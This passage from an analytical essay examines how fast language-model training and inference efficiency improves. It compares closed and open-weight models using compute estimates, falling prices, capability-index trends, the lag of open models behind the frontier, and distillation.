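With the right figure and the same coefficients, scale contributes only about +0.5. The score rises by 1.8 in log-odds from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3, so scale explains roughly a quarter of the increase. (The published table gives the total as +2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5, which appears to be a mistake.) The remaining 1.3 or so is equivalent to a 50-fold gain in compute efficiency in about a year and a half. The other mixture-of-experts models in the data would need the same correction, which would also change the coefficients, so the 50-fold figure is only a rough guide.

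The corrected result nearly reverses the study's conclusion for public models. DeepSeek used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, but most of its improvement came from better methods and data. The corrected result also explains why DeepSeek ranks last among the main developers in the study, even though its efficiency was widely reported.

Even a corrected version of this check couldn't show whether closed developers have an advantage, because it leaves out the large closed models. A useful test would need compute figures for perhaps a dozen closed models, each accurate to within a factor of two or three.

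### What developers say about their own efficiency

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known estimate from inside a closed developer in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, most of them small (around 1.2×), some about 2×, and every once in a while a very large one of about 10×. He said that in 2020 his team had estimated progress at 1.68× a year, and that it had probably sped up a lot since: "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year."

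The 1.68× figure appears to come from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, since their 44-fold gain over seven years is about 1.7× a year. If so, the rise from 1.68× to 4× is between different kinds of model as well as different years.

Amodei knows the results of Anthropic's private experiments, so his guess of 4× a year is better informed than most. It is also close to the 3× and 6× a year estimated from public data, which suggests that closed developers weren't improving at a very different rate. But he linked to another estimate in the same passage, so public figures may have influenced his guess. He was also writing in defense of export controls on chips, and he used the 4× trend to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not a breakthrough.

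Amodei argued that if costs fall 4× a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost eight times lower would be normal. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and Amodei said Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so the real ratio was perhaps three to eight. On these numbers, DeepSeek's recipe was no more efficient than Anthropic's would have been by then. Outsiders can't check Amodei's factor of two.

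#### Could the 4× count some gains twice?

Amodei measured efficiency in dollars and wrote that running a model more efficiently on its hardware, or moving to newer hardware, has the same effect as a better algorithm. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, objects that Amodei's 4× figure may therefore include gains that others count as growth in compute. If so, multiplying it by the growth in compute would count those gains twice. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models and finds it strange to be correcting Amodei.

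One of his examples concerns utilisation. Suppose Anthropic runs its chips at 60% utilisation, then buys more. The larger cluster spends more time on communication, so utilisation drops to 40%, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. Amodei might count that recovery as a 1.5× multiplier, but to an outside observer, Anthropic has bought more chips and its utilisation is the same as before.

His other example is a new chip that does arithmetic faster when it uses fewer bits per number. Engineers adapt the training method to the lower precision, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. An outsider would probably attribute that reduction to the better chip.

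Measures based on FLOP mostly avoid this problem because they count the operations in a training run, regardless of their price or the speed of the chips. Hardware also probably accounts for only a modest part of Amodei's figure. Byrnes cites Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys about 30% more operations each year. If the 4× includes that gain, about 3.1× is left.

Byrnes's second reason for doubting the figure is that seven years of work on transformers at 4× a year would add up to a gain of about 16,000×, which he considers absurd. He finds less than a tenfold gain since 2018 from changes to the core algorithm, apart from the transformer itself and the 2022 correction to the balance of model size and data. He counts better data and longer context windows separately.

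Byrnes also looked at nanochat, a small public model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in this 600-fold saving. He splits the remaining factor of 100, or about 1.9× a year, between better data, algorithms and engineering.

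Commenters replied that Amodei had given 4× as the current rate, not the rate for the whole period. Byrnes accepted this but still thinks Amodei's account implies at least 3,000× over seven years. That seems too high, because if progress ran at 1.68× a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4× by 2025, the total over seven years would be about 330×.

Byrnes also doubts that progress has sped up much, because the easy discoveries should have come first. One commenter answered that far more researchers now work on the problem. The person who wrote MIRI's 60× analysis also thought progress might well be considerably faster than in 2020.

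Another commenter collected published utilisation figures for large training runs. The figures ranged from 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019 to 55% for a 2024 run on 12,000 chips, and Meta reported 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Engineers have therefore worked hard on utilisation mostly to keep it from falling. This supports Byrnes's view that such work can't produce exponential gains for years. It also means that if Amodei did count each recovery of lost utilisation as a multiplier, his figure could be well above what outsiders would measure.

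The same commenter argued that Byrnes had underestimated the gains from algorithms by relying on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which tested only a handful of techniques. DeepSeek and Moonshot have described many others, including an optimiser called Muon that may give about a 2× efficiency gain by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these techniques were important but came after the period the team had studied, which ended in 2023. Public models already have these gains, because DeepSeek and Moonshot published the methods.

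People disagreed about whether better data should count as an efficiency gain. One commenter had always assumed that Amodei's multipliers included it, since developers filter text with algorithms, but Byrnes thinks Amodei's wording suggests he meant architecture and engineering. Amodei clearly left out reinforcement learning for reasoning, which he discussed separately as a change of paradigm, so Anthropic's total gain, including reasoning, could have exceeded 4× a year.

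#### An old closed model that beat newer public ones

The discussion of Byrnes's essay also included one direct comparison between closed and public models. DeepMind never released its 2021 model Gopher but did publish the model's size and training data. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage, Gopher matched two public model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute.

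This is better evidence than most because it doesn't rely on guesses about compute. It suggests that a leading closed developer was once about ten times as efficient as some public developers were two years later. But Pythia and Cerebras-GPT weren't the best public models of their time, and the gap might differ on another test.

The reason for the gap is unclear. DeepMind published its method, but the commenter found no technique in the paper that obviously explained the gap. Byrnes suggests that the training data explains it. Gopher's training collection included 4 million books, with about 20 times as much book text as the public collection used to train the other two models, and far more news. If he is right, other developers couldn't copy the advantage even after reading about it, because they didn't have the books.

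#### Newer claims from OpenAI and Meta

According to VentureBeat, a leaked draft of OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 said that the model improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency "by more than 10x". Over the two years between the models, that would be a little over 3× a year. OpenAI removed the line from the final version, and a spokesperson said it was not accurate, so it can't be used as evidence.

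The most recent first-hand figure comes from Meta, which in April 2026 released Muse Spark, its first major model since it moved away from open weights. Meta said it had rebuilt its pre-training over nine months, with changes to architecture, optimisation and data, and could now reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick "with over an order of magnitude less compute". Maverick had come out a year earlier, so this is a gain of more than 10× in a year, excluding any improvement in reinforcement learning.

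Meta tested its new recipe by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to them, and working out how much compute the recipe would need to match Maverick. This is the right kind of comparison, since one company measured its own old and new methods. But it relies on extrapolation from small models, and Meta has an obvious interest in reporting a large efficiency gain.

The gain also doesn't show that the frontier moved tenfold in a year. If Meta had fallen behind by 2025, part of the improvement would come from adopting methods that OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek already used. Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index at its release, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That rank is more consistent with Meta catching up than pulling ahead. Meta hasn't disclosed Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture or training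 data, so outsiders can't check the size of the gain.

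## What do falling prices say about gains inside closed models?

Developers publish what they charge for closed models but withhold compute figures, so price is an obvious substitute. Outsiders can tell from prices that running a closed model of a given ability has become much cheaper, but they can learn much less about the compute needed to train one.

The price of a task, such as answering a test question, has three parts:

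price per task = tokens used × hardware cost per token × markup

The markup is the price divided by the hardware cost. If the margin is the share of the price left after paying for hardware, the markup is 1 / (1 − margin).

A better algorithm for running a model reduces the number of operations per task, by using either fewer tokens or fewer operations per token. To isolate that gain from a fall in price, a researcher has to remove the effects of changes in the markup and in the cost per operation. The cost per operation falls when chips get cheaper and when engineers use more of their capacity.

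If the hardware for a task costs 25 cents, a developer that cuts its margin from 75% to 50% halves its price from $1 to 50 cents with no technical change. A technical gain can also leave the price unchanged. If better algorithms cut the hardware cost from 50 cents to 25 and the developer still charges $1, its margin rises from 50% to 75% and outsiders can't see the gain in the price.

### From a 5–10× fall in price to a 3× gain

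*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the price of a given benchmark score has fallen. The researchers collected token prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's test runs, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per question.

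For each benchmark, they fitted

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% intervals. AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software.

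| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware gains removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) |
| AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32×) | Too few models | Too few models |

Their estimate that algorithms improve about 3× a year comes from the last column. To remove hardware gains, they assumed that costs fall 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. But in the Epoch AI estimate they cite, a dollar buys about 30% more performance each year. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5× for GPQA Diamond and 3.6× for AIME.

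The choice of models matters more than this correction. When all the open-weight models are included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2× a year. That is less than the assumed hardware gain, so the algorithmic part comes out at 0.85×, which would mean algorithms got slightly worse. For AIME it is 1.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. The 3× rate therefore applies only to the most cost-efficient open models.

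The rate also varies with ability. For the highest GPQA Diamond scores, prices fell 31× a year, compared with 1.7× for the lowest.

### Why the estimate comes from open models

Gundlach and colleagues turned to open-weight models because anyone with enough chips can host one. If one host charges far more than its costs, another can undercut it, so competition should push the price towards the cost of the hardware. A single company sets the price of a closed model, and outsiders don't know its margin.

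This correction is sensible, but it relies again on the public sample that prices were supposed to replace. The 3× figure describes models whose weights anyone can download, so applying it to closed models requires assuming that their algorithms improve at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assume this on the grounds that open models follow the frontier with a lag of a few months to a year.

They also divide the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones to estimate how much competition lowered prices. The ratio is about 1.2 for GPQA Diamond and 2.5 for AIME, using the figures for all models in place of a separate closed rate. But efficiency gains that closed developers found and public developers lacked could produce the same ratio, and the method would count them as a fall in margins.

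There is some evidence that competition has lowered prices. In the middle range of GPQA Diamond scores, closed models' prices dropped suddenly while open models' prices didn't, which looks more like the result of a price war than of a technical discovery. The investment firm a16z also lists competition between hosts of open models as a reason for lower margins and prices across the industry.

OpenAI's reported finances, by contrast, suggest that hardware costs may have fallen faster than prices. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* cites internal figures, obtained by The Information, showing that the company's "compute margin" rose from about 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025. This margin is the share of revenue left after paying to run models for paying users. The average markup (revenue divided by that running cost) therefore rose from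 about 1.5 to 3.3, which is roughly 1.6× a year. If the markup on API sales rose as quickly, a 5× yearly fall in price would mean an 8× fall in cost.

However, OpenAI's API margin may have moved differently, because the reported figure includes ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI raised that figure partly by launching a more expensive subscription and paying less to rent computing power. The figure also depends on the accounting, and Epoch AI estimated a gross margin of only about 30% during the period when OpenAI was running GPT-5. So outsiders don't know how large the margin is on a particular closed model, or even whether it has been rising or falling.

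Even for a single model, the causes of a price cut are hard to separate. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. OpenAI said that a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped to balance the load between servers and to reorganise calculations that left chips idle (Willison, 2026). Keeping chips busier lowers the cost of each operation without reducing the number of operations. Some of the changes also avoided operations altogether, which would count as an algorithmic gain in running the model. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower margin, and the size of each contribution cannot be determined from the new price.

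### Why price trends differ so much

Published estimates of how fast prices fall range from less than 2× to 900× a year. The highest come from Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token of the cheapest model to reach various benchmark scores. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40× a year, and the rates for other scores and tests ranged from 9× to 900×. The 900× rate appears to be for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four models over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Extrapolating such a short series to a full year exaggerates the trend.

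Prices per token also leave out how many tokens a model uses. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes a comparison on a set of university-level mathematics problems, in which OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% and GPT-5.2 reached the same score eight months later with 5 million. A price per token would not reflect this roughly ninefold reduction. But the reduction could overstate the gain, because GPT-5.2 may use more operations per token.

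Epoch AI's September 2026 report, *The plunging price of thought*, accounts for the number of tokens used. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 13× a year since 2023, averaged over five tests of mathematics, science and games. Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66% a quarter (about 75× a year). Two years later, they were falling 32% a quarter (about 5× a year).

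A temporary monopoly could explain part of this difference. The first developer to reach a new level of performance can charge a high price until rivals catch up, and then has to lower it. Epoch AI mentions this explanation but didn't test it. If it is right, changing profit margins contribute most to the fastest price falls, which come from the models nearest the frontier.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model and estimated that, across the whole market, the price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7) from January 2025 to July 2026. Central estimates ranged from 1.4× to 2.4× a year under other ways of handling errors in the capability scores and choosing the benchmarks behind them.

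Part of the gap arises because the other studies follow the cheapest or most efficient models. But when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, its price still fell only 1.6× or 2.3× a year, depending on the level. The period studied probably matters too. All of the decline in 2025 came from new models, half of it in two months, and there was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

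Whether Zhu estimates that the price of a completed task rose or fell depends on the time window. The estimated annual change is a 36% rise in the series starting in April 2025, more than a doubling in the one starting in September 2025, and a 38% fall in the one starting in March 2026. All the 95% intervals include zero change, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the paper. The data are weak because Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months.

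Zhu also found signs that developers had trained on six of the benchmarks linking older and newer models. Leaving these out hardly changed the ranking of models, but it did change the distances between them. With one common correction for measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 2.1× to 1.4×. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6× a year for training efficiency also depends on distances along a capability index, so it might be similarly sensitive.

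### Cheaper to run isn't cheaper to train

Even a perfect measure of what a model costs to run would not show what it cost to train. A model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token to run, however long its developer trained it, while training it on D tokens of text takes 6ND operations. A developer can therefore lower running costs by spending more to train a smaller model on more text.

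DeepMind's Chinchilla formula gives an idea of the size of this trade-off. According to the formula, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has the same prediction error as one with 10 billion parameters trained on about 50 trillion. The smaller model needs half as many operations per token to run but about 2.5 times as much training compute:

| Model | Operations per token when running | Training compute |
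| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 40 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 billion parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 20 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If a developer replaced the first model with the second and passed on the saving, the price would halve, even though nobody had improved an algorithm and training had become 2.5 times as expensive. An outsider who saw only the price might conclude that algorithms had become twice as efficient. The developer would recover the extra training cost after processing about 90 trillion tokens for customers. According to a16z, training on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends is a major cause of falling prices.

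Distillation has a similar effect, because the price of running a small student model can fall while total training compute, including the teacher's, rises. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* also mentions quantisation, storing each parameter with fewer bits. This reduces the memory a finished model needs but not the compute used to train it.

Training can also become more efficient without any change in price. If a developer reaches the same ability with a quarter of the training text and the same model size, training compute falls by three quarters, but the model still costs as much per token to run.

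*The Price of Progress* and the 2024 study of text prediction both estimate efficiency gains of about 3× a year, the first for running models and the second for training them. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the intervals are wide and there is no particular reason for the two rates to be equal. If developers scale parameters and training text together, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a ninefold saving in training compute would make each token only three times cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) nevertheless treats the match as agreement between two measures of efficiency, and gives the price-based estimate half the weight in its average.

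### What prices can bound

As long as a developer isn't selling at a loss, the price is an upper limit on what it costs to run the model. Combined with a guess at the highest plausible margin on an older model, this gives a minimum for how far costs have fallen. If the older model's margin was at most m, then

fall in cost ≥ (1 − m) × fall in price

The largest price drop in *The plunging price of thought* is from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna. o3 was priced at about $0.30 per question on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, Luna matched its score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. Even if 90% of o3's price was profit and OpenAI makes no profit on Luna, OpenAI's own cost per question fell more than 70-fold.

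Better chips can't explain all of that, although how much they contribute is uncertain. Operations per dollar grow about 1.3× a year, but running a model also depends on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6×. If the same ratio applied to what a dollar buys, hardware would have improved about 2.3× a year, or 3.5× over 18 months. That would still leave a 20-fold reduction from other causes, which could include a smaller or distilled model, fewer tokens, chips that sit idle less, and training aimed at the test.

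The limit doesn't hold if OpenAI sells Luna below cost to win customers, and Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may keep list prices far from costs. Margins matter less over longer periods, because a developer can't keep cutting them forever. Cutting a margin from 75% to 50% within one year doubles the apparent annual rate of progress, but spreading the same cut over three years multiplies it by only 1.26.

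All these estimates measure how fast the price of matching an earlier model's performance falls. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3× to 18× a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Prices also can't put an upper limit on training compute, because a developer can train even a small, cheap model on a very large amount of text.

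## What do capability trends and the lag of open models reveal?

Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress from closed models' scores and release dates. They can take the growth in frontier capability and subtract the part that extra compute explains. They can also measure how far open-weight models, whose compute is better known, lag behind closed ones.

### Removing the effect of compute

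In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year on their index, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At a scaling slope of 0.168, the average for Meta's Llama families, developers would have needed

e^(0.55 / 0.168) ≈ 26

times more training compute each year to get that rise from scale alone. In other words, effective compute grew about 26× a year. Dividing 26 by the actual growth in compute leaves the contribution of algorithms, which here includes better data and post-training. The outer columns use the lowest and highest slopes among the Llama families.

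| Yearly growth in frontier compute | Algorithms, k = 0.12 | Algorithms, k = 0.168 | Algorithms, k = 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 49× | 13× | 8× |
| 5× | 20× | 5× | 3× |
| 10× | 10× | 2.6× | 1.6× |

The interval around 0.55 adds further uncertainty. If compute grew 5× a year and k is 0.168, algorithms could have contributed anywhere from 3× to 11× a year.

The calculation depends on the compute of the record-setting models, which may have grown much more slowly than the compute of the largest training runs. A May 2026 table from Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. From GPT-4 to either of the larger models, compute grew around 4× a year. But GPT-4.5 scored below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. GPT-5, which did set a record, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to the table, only three times as much as GPT-4. That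 is growth of 1.6× a year, which would imply algorithmic progress of 16× a year.

The 16× estimate of algorithmic progress may be too high, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5's compute "Speculative", so the true value could be 30 times as high. Compute would then have grown 6.6× a year, and algorithms would have contributed 4×. Second, scores rose only 0.44 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is slower than the fitted trend. Using that slower rate would cut the 16× to about 8×.

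There is even less data on models after GPT-5. The table has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The growth of OpenAI's total chip fleet, roughly threefold a year, is only a loose guide.

### Why did scores rise faster after April 2024?

The yearly rise of 0.55 is an average over a period in which progress sped up. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with one change in slope, the change came in April 2024. The best scores rose 0.35 a year before then and 0.69 a year afterwards. Their test isn't very reliable, since it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data. But Epoch AI found much the same on the ECI, where the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI also points to a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation that rates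 models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

Faster growth in training compute is very unlikely to have caused the bend. At a slope of 0.168, effective compute grew 8× a year before the bend and 60× a year after it. If algorithms had kept improving at the same rate, the yearly growth in training compute would have had to rise more than sevenfold, for example from 5× to 37×. The compute used in known training runs grew far more slowly than that.

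Reasoning training is a better explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend by how well they predicted later results. On three of the four measures of capability, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

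The April 2024 breakpoint comes five months before the first reasoning models, possibly because the fit uses two joined lines, which can change slope but can't jump. If the real trend jumped in September, the fitted line might start rising earlier to meet the higher scores.

DeepSeek's models show the effect of reasoning training without data on a closed developer's compute. ECI points can be converted into compute using the two models that fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 apart on Ho and colleagues' index, so at the Llama slope, ten times the compute adds about 9 ECI points.

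| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute | Efficiency gain over the model above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.9 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5× in a month |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4× in ten months |

DeepSeek gained about as much from turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 as it did over the rest of 2025. These figures are rough because each score has an interval several points wide and the slope comes from non-reasoning Llama models.

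A steeper slope could account for the whole acceleration. If reasoning models gain about twice as much from each increase in compute, so that k rose from 0.168 to 0.33, then effective compute grew about 8× a year both before and after April 2024. Algorithms would have improved once, by increasing the gain from compute, and their yearly contribution need not have risen since then. Nobody has published a slope for a closed developer's reasoning models.

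Some of the gain also comes from models using more compute to answer, which this calculation counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute for answering and long chains of reasoning within the same few months, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain skills. Epoch AI found it on three of four measures. Those three consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which tests whether models can write working code for unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts without outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

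An evaluator with inside access might separate these causes. According to Globaïa, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, based partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and on unreleased models. But METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

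### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models were on average about four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

Epoch AI tested for significance by resampling its benchmark scores many times and recalculating the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier record-holder if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. This test is generous, because a model can pass it while probably still being worse. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

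The difference in scores also suggests a longer lag. Open models scored on average 8 points below the frontier (90% interval 7–11). The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, is an example of the stricter version. It scores 151.6. The first closed model to exceed that score appears to have been Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind at release, and the lag grew each day until a better open model replaced it.

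In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The lag varied widely. On WeirdML, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but DeepSeek-R1 came only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully match it.

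The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for understanding photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Open models may lag further in practical usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas the open models of summer 2026 could handle many of the coding tasks that people pay Anthropic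 for.

### Does a steady lag mean equal efficiency?

A steady lag means that open and closed models have improved at about the same rate. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best ECI score rose 33 points, while the average gap between open and closed models grew only from 7 points to 8. At the Llama slope, these gains correspond to about a 4,000-fold increase in frontier effective compute, while the ratio of closed to open effective compute rose only from about 6 to about 7.

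But it doesn't follow that the two groups are equally efficient, because the gap in scores combines two differences:

gap = k × ln(closed compute / open compute) + (b of closed − b of open)

An 8-point gap could come entirely from closed models having about seven times as much training compute as open models. If the ratio is smaller than that, closed models must have better algorithms and data (a higher b), and if it is larger, open models must.

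| Compute of closed models relative to open ones | Implied difference in efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| 3× | Closed models are 2.5× as efficient |
| 7× | About equal |
| 20× | Open models are 2.7× as efficient |

The few available figures suggest that closed models use around ten times as much training compute as open ones. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A tenfold difference in training compute would make open models about 1.4 times as efficient as closed ones. However, compute spending also covers experiments and serving customers, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction, so closed models could still be much more efficient.

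Even the rates of algorithmic progress could differ. Suppose closed developers increased their compute 5× a year and open developers 3×. To keep the gap in scores constant, open models' efficiency would have to grow by a yearly factor 1.7 times as large, for example 5× compared with 3×. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically, and guesses that the gap in total compute budgets hasn't changed much. If that's right, the two groups' efficiency has improved at similar rates. But Epoch AI calls the evidence confusing, partly because the models with the most compute often aren't the best ones.

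### Matching DeepSeek-V3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

An open model with published training details can put an upper limit on the compute needed to match an earlier closed model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 on the ECI, compared with 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June. This three-point lead corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei instead judged V3 to be behind Sonnet by about the same factor, so it's reasonable to treat the two models as equals.

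DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so by December 2024 that much compute was enough to reach Sonnet's level. Closed developers could adopt DeepSeek's published methods, which puts a rough lower limit on how efficiently they could train such a model from early 2025. The comparison sets no upper limit, because Anthropic might by then have needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's compute without outsiders knowing.

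Estimating the efficiency of Sonnet itself requires its training compute, which can be inferred from Amodei's statement that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's figure is unsuitable because it rests at least partly on benchmark scores. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, the same assumptions as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $20 million to $60 million would buy 1.4 to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4 to 13 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

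At Amodei's guess of 4× a year, DeepSeek's six extra months would account for a factor of two. The rest could come from DeepSeek being more efficient than its rivals, from progress being faster than 4× a year, or from DeepSeek training on other models' outputs.

A more recent pair of models shows how wide the range becomes without any statement about training cost. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. OpenAI's o3, released nine months earlier, scores 147.3 but has no compute figure.

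| If o3's training compute was | Kimi K2.5's saving | Fall in compute a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7× | 2× |
| 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7× | 12× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 17× | 38× |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's guess for o1, o3's predecessor. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o without much extra compute, and it estimated GPT-4o's compute from benchmark scores. Its often-quoted estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used a tenth of o1's compute has the same weakness.

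### How much do open models owe to closed ones?

According to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs*, developers with little compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Ho doubts that the first two give them much of an advantage. The leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries, and they can copy published methods too. Copying also takes time, since a new training run might last three months even if a developer knew exactly what to do. Distillation, by contrast, mainly helps the followers.

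There is little public evidence about how much closed models' outputs have helped open models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Ho estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens this way, compared with the roughly 4 billion that can be enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that many prompts would yield 1 billion tokens. These figures suggest distillation could have happened on a useful scale, but they don't show how much any particular model gained from it.

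Experiments with open models give a better idea of the possible gain. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from R1. For the resulting models, Ho finds savings in pre-training compute of several times on GPQA Diamond and of several orders of magnitude on MATH. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that distillation passes on some skills much better than others. It also works less well in smaller models:

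| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

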